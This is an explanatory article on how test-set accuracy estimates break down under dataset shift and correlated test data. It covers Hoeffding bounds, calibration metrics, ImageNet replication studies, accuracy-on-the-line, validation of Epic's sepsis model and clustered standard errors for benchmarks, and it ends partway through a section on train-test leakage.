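# Risk estimates when the i.i.d. assumption fails: model accuracy, uncertainty and abstention under dataset shift

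## What a test-set score estimates and what it assumes

A predictive model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and guesses its label, an unknown fact about it such as which animal the photograph shows or whether the email is spam. A model that chooses among fixed categories is a classifier. Developers fit the model to a training set of examples whose labels they already know, then count its errors on a test set, or held-out set, of labelled examples they kept apart. A claim such as "this model is 90% accurate" nearly always reports such a count. People read it as a forecast that the model will be right about nine times in ten on the cases it meets in use.

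Using a test-set score to estimate a model's error rate in later use assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one, in the test set and in later use, is a separate draw from one fixed probability distribution. Throws of a single die satisfy this assumption, even if the die is loaded. Medical records, street scenes and email often violate it, because patient populations change, cameras age and spammers rewrite their messages. Researchers study how wrong the estimate becomes when the assumption fails, whether a model's stated confidence gives any warning, whether anyone can estimate the new error rate without labelling new data, and when a model should decline to answer.

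### Loss, risk and the held-out average

A loss function measures how bad a single prediction is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model's risk is its expected loss on a given distribution, which is its average loss over an endless supply of examples from that distribution. With 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate.

A model's risk depends on the data distribution, so the same model can have a different risk in each place it is used. Training and test data come from the source distribution, and the data the model receives in use come from the target distribution. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model wants to know its risk on the target distribution, but a test-set score estimates its risk on the source distribution.

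Nobody can compute a risk exactly, for the same reason that nobody knows the average height of a large population without measuring every person in it, a comparison that Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses to introduce the subject. The practical substitute is a sample average:

test error = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example *n*) / *n*

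The two parts of the i.i.d. assumption have different roles in this formula. Identical distribution makes the average loss an unbiased estimate of the risk. If each test example comes from the distribution of interest, the expected loss on each one equals the risk, and so does the expected value of the average. This step doesn't require independence, because expectations add even when the examples are dependent.

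When the losses are independent, their average becomes a more precise estimate as the number of examples grows. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so if each loss has standard deviation σ, the average of *n* losses has standard deviation σ/√*n*. Halving the typical error of the estimate therefore takes four times as many examples.

Suppose the test examples are not independent because a tester picks one photograph at random and copies it 10,000 times. The test error is still unbiased, but it can only be 0% or 100%, and it is no more precise than a test on one photograph. Now suppose the tester collects 10,000 independent photographs to learn how the model will do on cartoons. The test error then precisely estimates the model's error rate on photographs rather than on cartoons.

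The test examples must also have played no part in building the model. A model that merely memorised its training examples would make no errors on them but might do no better than chance on others. According to MLweb's online course page *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, data used to tune hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose by trial, also no longer give a valid estimate.

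### How far the test error can stray

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that bounds the sampling error of such an average for any finite *n*. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for sums of independent quantities that each lie between known limits. For losses between 0 and 1 it becomes

P(|test error − source risk| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²)

where exp is the exponential function and *t* is the tolerated gap. To find the margin that holds with probability 95%, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for *t*, which gives *t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). With *n* = 10,000 that is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A model with 90% accuracy on 10,000 independent test examples therefore has a source accuracy between about 88.6% and 91.4%, by a procedure that fails at most one time in twenty. The bound requires nothing of the model, and nothing of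 the data beyond independence and the limits on the loss.

The central limit theorem gives a narrower margin, because it implies that the average of many independent losses is approximately normally distributed. For a model with error rate *e*, the standard deviation of a single 0-1 loss is √(*e*(1 − *e*)). At 90% accuracy this is 0.3, so the standard deviation of the average over 10,000 examples is 0.003, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 0.6 percentage points, in either direction. Hoeffding's margin is more than twice as wide, partly because it covers the worst case, a model that is right half the time, and partly because it is guaranteed, while the normal interval is approximate. The approximation is poor when errors are very rare. If the model makes no mistakes on the test set, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while Hoeffding's margin is still 1.4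 points.

The same arithmetic shows how large a test set should be. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that a margin of one percentage point requires about 10,000 examples by the normal approximation in its worst case, and roughly 15,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. The Hoeffding figure covers error in one direction only, and covering both directions requires about 18,400.

All of these margins surround the source risk. The gap that matters to a user has two parts:

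test error − target risk = (test error − source risk) + (source risk − target risk)

More test examples shrink the first bracket but not the second. With a million examples, Hoeffding's margin falls to 0.14 points, but the test score may still be 20 points away from the figure the user needs. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease found mainly in older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or physical activity. A test set drawn from the same samples would have confirmed the near-perfect score with a narrow interval, but that score would have had little to do with performance on real patients.

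### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target joint distributions of inputs and labels. A joint distribution is the product of how often each input occurs and the probability of each label given that input. It is also the product of how often each label occurs and the distribution of inputs with that label. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), the first factorization suits problems where the input causes the label, and the second suits problems where the label causes the input. The common names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

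Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The textbook's example is a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but anything a viewer would call a cat is still labeled a cat.

Under label shift, the class frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Diseases and symptoms are the standard example. Suppose that 90% of people with influenza cough, as do 10% of other patients, and that these rates stay fixed. At a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have influenza, 90 of those cough, and so do 90 of the other 900, so a coughing patient has influenza with probability 50%. In an epidemic, 300 of every 1,000 patients have influenza. Now 270 of those cough, and so do 70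 of the other 700, so the correct prediction for a coughing patient rises to 79% even though the rate of coughing in each group is unchanged.

Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the input. The textbook's example is the name of a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a model trained on one region's usage is wrong about the same drink in another. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time. Label shift also changes the probability of a label given the input, as the influenza example shows. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* keeps the two separate by reserving "concept shift" for cases in which the distribution of inputs within each class changes as well. The new class frequencies are enough to work out the new probabilities under label shift, but not under concept shift. Concept shift can also occur without any change in the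 inputs. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, the pictures would look the same, but the model would be wrong about every animal it used to get right.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" or "target shift" for label shift. It says these two assumptions are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with. Neither reason is evidence that a particular shift satisfies them, and the paper studies a wider class of shifts that includes both.

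Distribution shift entered AI safety as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. They called the problem "robustness to distributional change" and described speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that did badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident in their wrong transcriptions, which some of them had seen in their own work. They also imagined a cleaning robot that learned its methods on factory floors and used the same harsh chemicals in an office. They objected that most machine learning systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract" that assures good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is hard to check and rarely true. They wanted a model that often performs well on a new distribution and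 "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Later work, such as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), has connected methods for handling shift with other safety concerns, including fairness and security.

### Confidence and calibration

Flagging predictions that may be wrong requires some measure of their reliability, and most classifiers already produce one. A neural network computes a score for each class, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the largest number is the prediction, and that number is the model's confidence. These numbers have the form of probabilities, but the confidence may not match how often the model is right, so this has to be measured.

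Calibration is that match. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used to define it, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort them into bins, for instance everything between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

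ECE = sum over bins of (examples in bin / *n*) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, compares each predicted probability with the outcome. With two classes, it is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave to one of the classes and *y* is 1 if that class was correct and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. With more classes, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) sums the squared differences over all classes, a convention that doubles the score in the two-class case.

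The table gives the probability of spam that three invented models assign to ten emails, five spam and five legitimate. A probability of 50% counts as a prediction of "legitimate".

| Emails | True label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | spam | 99% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | spam | 1% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | legitimate | 1% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | legitimate | 99% | 50% | 80% |
| **Accuracy** | | 80% | 50% | 80% |
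| **Average confidence** | | 99% | 50% | 80% |
| **ECE** | | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.196 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Model A is fairly accurate but badly calibrated, because it assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time. Model B is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting email, because it gives every email the same probability of being spam, the overall frequency of spam. Model C sorts the emails as well as model A does and is also perfectly calibrated, yet its ECE is zero, the same as model B's.

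The Brier score separates all three models because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster gives the true probability. If the true probability is *q* and the model gives *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *p* = *q*. The average score over many predictions equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the class frequencies and is 0.25 here. Resolution measures how far the model's groupings separate spam from the rest, and is 0 for model B and 0.09 for models A and C. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, which is 0.036 for model A and zero for models B and C. The ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) points out, and a model can get a perfect ECE by always predicting the overall frequency of spam, as model B does.

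The ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose half of a model's predictions have 82% confidence and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have 88% confidence and are right 78% of the time. With a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the ECE is zero, but splitting that bin at 0.85 shows a gap of ten points in each half. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several hospitals, puts equal numbers of images in each bin because equal-width bins at high confidence can be empty when one class is rare. It also reports measures that need no bins. An ECE is hard to interpret without its binning scheme, and it should be reported with accuracy or a Brier score.

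Real networks have behaved like model A. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 categories. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggested that this overconfidence comes from the training loss, which penalises a low probability on the true label. Once a large network gets nearly every training example right, it can reduce that loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the same loss, measured on test data, got worse. These figures describe networks from 2017 and are out of date.

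Calibration, like risk, depends on both the model and the distribution. A shift that makes a test score wrong can also make the model's confidence wrong, so confidence is not an independent check on the score. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* found that confidence does go wrong on shifted data. In the influenza example, a model that gives every coughing patient a 50% probability of influenza is perfectly calibrated for those patients at the first clinic. During the epidemic it still gives 50%, but 79% of coughing patients have the disease.

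## When deployment data follow a different distribution

The gap between a model's target risk and its source risk can arise in two ways. The inputs may occur with different frequencies, or the model's expected loss on the same input may change. A short derivation separates the two. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of an input *x* under the source distribution, and *q*(*x*) its probability under the target distribution. The source loss at *x* is the model's expected loss on *x* when the label follows the source distribution, and the target loss at *x* is the same quantity when the label follows the target distribution. With 0-1 loss, both are error rates on that one input. Averaging over inputs gives the two risks:

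source risk = sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × source loss at *x*

target risk = sum over *x* of *q*(*x*) × target loss at *x*

Now imagine an intermediate case in which the inputs come from the target distribution but their labels still follow the source probabilities. The risk there is the sum of *q*(*x*) × source loss at *x*. Adding and subtracting it splits the gap:

target risk − source risk = input term + loss term

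input term = sum over *x* of (*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)) × source loss at *x*

loss term = sum over *x* of *q*(*x*) × (target loss at *x* − source loss at *x*)

The input term is positive when inputs that the model handles badly become more common. It is zero when frequencies change only among inputs with equal loss, so the data can change visibly without changing the risk. Under covariate shift the loss term is zero, because the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Label shift usually contributes to both terms. In the influenza example, the epidemic made coughs more common and also made a cough stronger evidence of influenza.

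In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from this decomposition and warn that it describes only an average. In their example, an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. The overall difference may not matter clinically, but accuracy for some subgroup of patients may have fallen far enough to do harm.

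### Easy and hard cases

Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. In the source data, 90% of cases are easy, so the source risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. In deployment, half the cases are hard, so the target risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. The model's error rate on each kind of case is unchanged, so the loss term is zero and the input term accounts for the entire 10-percentage-point increase.

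A test on 10,000 source cases would give an error rate near 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 7.0% to 8.0%. The error rate in use is 17.5%, more than nine points above the top of that interval. Testing more source cases would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A tester who had recorded which cases were hard, and who knew the new mix of hard and easy cases, could get the right number by reweighting the error rates for the two groups. This is the simplest form of importance weighting, and it can't be done from the overall error rate alone.

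Suppose the hard cases also become harder, and the model now gets 40% of them wrong in deployment. The target risk is then 22.5%, and the gap of 15 points splits into an input term of 10 and a loss term of 5. That split depends on the order of the two changes. If the error rate on hard cases changes first, while the mix is still 90/10, the risk rises by only one point, to 8.5%, and the change of mix then adds 14. Both calculations are correct, so when the inputs and losses change together, the share of the increase due to the new population has no unique value.

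Inputs that occur in only one distribution pose a further difficulty, because nobody can measure the source loss at an input that never occurs in the source data. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) therefore compare losses only on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the source and target data. They train a second classifier to predict which distribution an input came from, and treat the inputs it cannot classify confidently as shared.

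Their running example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method splits such a drop into three parts, each with a different remedy:

- Maryland may have more of the people whom the model already found difficult in West Virginia. Reweighting the West Virginia training data to resemble Maryland may then help.
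- People with the same demographics may have different chances of employment in the two states. The developers would then need new labels from Maryland, or additional variables that account for the difference.
- Maryland may have groups that were rare or absent in West Virginia. A survey of those groups would supply the missing examples.

The method needs some labelled cases from Maryland, so it can explain a drop that someone has already measured but cannot forecast one.

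### A bound from the distance between distributions

A forecast without target labels might start from how different the two distributions are. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. For any loss between 0 and 1,

|target risk − source risk| ≤ total variation distance

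where the distance is between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. To see why, write the gap as a sum over all input-label pairs of (target probability − source probability) × loss. Pairs that become rarer can only reduce this sum. Pairs that become more common add their increase in probability times a loss of at most 1, and those increases add up to exactly the total variation distance. Exchanging source and target gives the same limit in the other direction.

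In the example, 40% of the probability moves from easy cases to hard ones. If nothing changes within either group, the distance is 0.4 and the bound on target risk is 47.5%. The risk actually rises by 0.4 × (30% − 5%), or 10 points. The bound uses 100 points instead of the 25-point difference in error rates because it must also hold for a model that is always right on the cases that become rarer and always wrong on those that become more common. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it allows for errors on any set of inputs, while the errors of real models may be much more constrained.

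The distance can also be large for reasons unrelated to the task. If a new scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image, the training and deployment images have no overlap, so the distance is 1. The bound then allows any error rate from 0% to 100%, even for a model that ignores the corner.

According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the distance between the two distributions also cannot be reliably estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. Two collections of photographs, for instance, rarely share an image even if both come from the same distribution, so comparing the samples directly would suggest a distance of 1. The survey describes an alternative measure that considers only regions of inputs on which two models of a given type disagree. This measure is never larger than the original distance, and it can be estimated from unlabelled samples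 if the type of model is simple enough. The resulting bound still depends on some model of that type doing well on both distributions, which cannot be checked without target labels.

### Two rebuilt test sets

The bound permits almost any drop, so the size of real drops has to be measured. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, in a case where the shift should have been tiny. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, and for ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 pictures from the same parent collection as before. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 images by searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for uploads from a similar period, and paid crowdworkers to check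 the labels under the original instructions.

Every model tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of models hardly changed. The best model on the original ImageNet test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new set. AlexNet, an early network, came 64th on both.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Random variation was too small to account for it, because with 10,000 images it rarely changes a score by more than a point or two. Years of tuning models on the same test images might have inflated the old scores, but then the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, and they lost the least. The remaining explanation was that the old and new test images came from different distributions, even though the researchers had taken care to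 avoid this.

Recht and colleagues traced part of this difference to how labels were checked. Crowdworkers saw a grid of candidate images for a category and selected those that belonged to it. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, and images with a high frequency tend to be easy to classify. The researchers assembled three ImageNet test sets from one pool of candidates, using different selection rules, and removed the mislabelled images by hand.

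| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A data-cleaning detail therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of the more recent networks in the study. The main drop reported on ImageNet comes from the matched set, which was meant to be as difficult as the original.

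Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the new test set was harder because the matching relied on noisy measurements, with only about ten workers judging each image. They compared the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but on the next flip they land heads only half the time. Similarly, the Flickr pool probably contained many confusing images, some of which got a high selection frequency by luck. An ImageNet photograph with the same measured frequency was more likely to be clear, since ImageNet's creators had already filtered for clear images.

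To test this, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. In the earlier measurements, the new test set had looked slightly easier than the original, with an average frequency of 73% against 71%. In the repeat measurements, it was harder, at 80.7% against 85.2%. After they corrected statistically for the bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The correction explains about two-thirds of the ImageNet drop, which weakens the claim that models fail on new images of equal difficulty. The old score was still too high as a forecast of accuracy on the new photographs, most likely because they included more hard ones, as in the easy and hard example. A team that had full documentation and was explicitly trying to copy a distribution still produced a shift worth about eight points without noticing it, and few deployments match their test data with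 nearly as much care.

### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking suggested that target accuracy might be predictable after all. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For a network with 78.3% accuracy on the original test set, the line gives 66.7% on the new one, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so each point gained on the original test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one.

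In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how general this pattern is. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on source data against its accuracy on shifted data, using a probit scale. This scale expresses a percentage as a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. The points often fell close to a line. The table gives the R² of some of the fits, which is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for.

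| Source data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

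In further tests on several of these shifts, changing a model's size, training time or the amount of source data moved it along the line.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they warned against treating it as the true explanation. In the model, each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty. If a shift makes all images harder by the same amount, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. A fall of 0.5, for example, lowers accuracy from 95% to 87%, from 90% to 78%, or from 80% to 63%. The classifiers stay in the same order, and the better ones lose fewer percentage points.

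Where the pattern holds, a developer can choose the model with the best source accuracy and expect it to be among the best on the target. The developer can also label one set of target data, measure a few models on it, fit the line, and predict any other model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. The line has to be fitted because it seldom coincides with the diagonal on which the two accuracies are equal. Fitting it requires target labels or a substitute, such as the agreement between models' predictions.

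The pattern fails on some shifts, including several that Miller and colleagues documented. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The correlation was also weak for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, most notably random pixel noise, but strong for artificial fog. In the wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a line fitted to one group would mispredict the other group's accuracy.

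Higher accuracy on source data can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this negative correlation in *Accuracy on the wrong line* by combining wrong labels in the training data with "nuisance features", which are irrelevant to the task. A model that fits every training example, including the mislabelled ones, has to use nuisance features to tell the mislabelled examples apart. Each feature may have only a small influence, so accuracy on source data hardly falls, but a shift that changes many of them at once can have a large combined effect.

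Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and a correct "yes" has a score of 0.5. If a shift lowers the score by 0.01 through each of ten nuisance features, the score falls to 0.4 and the answer is still "yes". With a hundred such features, the score falls to −0.5 and the answer becomes wrong. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers, showing that under their conditions the probability of an error after the shift approaches one as the classifier uses more nuisance features. More training data can increase the risk of error, because a larger dataset with the same rate of labelling errors contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations, extra data that included wrong labels raised accuracy on the source distribution but lowered it after the shift.

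They found the same reversal in satellite images. They trained more than 400 networks on a dataset with an artificial link between region and label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted the noisy labels perfectly, those with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The correlation was positive without the noise, and weaker but still positive among networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels. Because the noise was extreme and the link was artificial, the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but gives little evidence of how often one occurs. A developer with no target labels has no direct way to tell whether higher source accuracy means higher or lower target accuracy.

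### A sepsis model in hospitals

A well-documented failure outside the laboratory involved a model that scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Evaluations of such models usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at the University of Michigan found 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction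 Model*, 2021). The model ranked about 37% of such pairs wrongly, compared with the 17% to 24% implied by Epic's figures. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Both the patients and the definition of sepsis differed from those in Epic's tests. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account of the study from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of federal agencies and excluded scores from after clinicians had begun to act. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but rested on a definition less meaningful to hospitals and patients. Both the input term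 and the loss term of the decomposition could therefore have changed, and the two AUROC figures do not show how much each contributed.

The model's weak performance was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model, covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65. Across the nine sites in one of the studies, AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. An average from other hospitals would have poorly predicted the model's performance at many of these sites.

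In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It did better than the first version at every site, and its AUROC was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, although performance still differed considerably between sites.

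| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the mix of cases explains part of the variation. The two systems with the lowest AUROC had more sepsis that began during a hospital stay, which is more complex and harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival, but comparing four sites that differ in many respects cannot establish that this is the cause. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The alerts may also have influenced the labels, since the study's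 definition of sepsis depended on whether clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues considered a large effect unlikely, because the older model had already been issuing alerts and recorded sepsis rates did not change.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of the label in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran the second version of the model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance, 0.89 under one common in research and 0.94 under one based on federal quality reporting. The patients and the model were the same in all three comparisons, so the input term was zero. The whole difference came from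 the definitions, which differ in what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and therefore in how early a warning has to come.

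## When examples are not independent or the test set is reused

A test score can be misleading even when deployment data follow the source distribution. If test questions are correlated with one another, the score is still right on average but less precise than its error bar indicates. If test examples are related to training examples, or developers choose models by their scores on the test set, the score usually makes a model look better than it is.

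### Correlated test questions

Reading-comprehension benchmarks often ask several questions about each passage of text. A model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so the questions on one passage form a cluster of correlated results. Let *m* be the number of questions in each cluster, σ the standard deviation of a single loss, and ρ the correlation between the losses on two questions from the same cluster. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. A cluster has *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs with covariance ρσ², so its total loss has variance

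*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

With independent questions the variance would be *m*σ². The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 passages, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the benchmark gives about as much information as 270 independent questions. For a model that scores 80%, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of 2.5 points in either direction, but the correct margin is 4.8 points. The narrower interval would contain the source accuracy only about 69% of the time. Adding new passages helps far more than writing more questions about the same ones. Doubling the questions on the same 100 passages to 2,000 raises the effective number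 only to about 300, and no number of questions on those passages can raise it above 333. The photograph copied 10,000 times is the extreme case, with a ρ of 1 and an effective sample of one.

In practice most values of ρ lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, although the range is wide. Clusters also differ in size, and nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error that needs neither equal clusters nor a value for ρ:

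clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

Here SE is the standard error that assumes independence, *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. Two questions on one passage add to the sum when both scores are above average or both are below, and reduce it when one is above and the other below. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks.

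| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM, school mathematics in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The variance grows with the square of the ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has ten translations of each problem, and its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, close to the value in the invented example. Several sampled answers to the same question also form a cluster, so counting each answer as a separate test example would shrink the error bar without adding any questions.

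The clustered formula still relies on the central limit theorem, which is unreliable for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained them. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. On clustered data with few questions, both the usual and the clustered intervals contained it less often than intended. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters reached the intended rate at every size. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small.

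For small sets of independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. If a model answers all 20 questions of a benchmark correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% instead of shrinking to zero width.

### Test examples related to training examples

A wider error bar cannot correct a test score that is wrong on average. Suppose a hospital has three scans of each patient and randomly assigns 80% of its scans to the training set. Each test scan then has a 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% chance of having at least one other scan of the same patient in the training set. If the model has memorised those patients' anatomy and diagnoses, it may misclassify only 2% of their scans but 20% of scans from new patients. The test error will be about 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%, and adding more scans split in the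 same way will not bring it closer to the 20% error rate on new patients.

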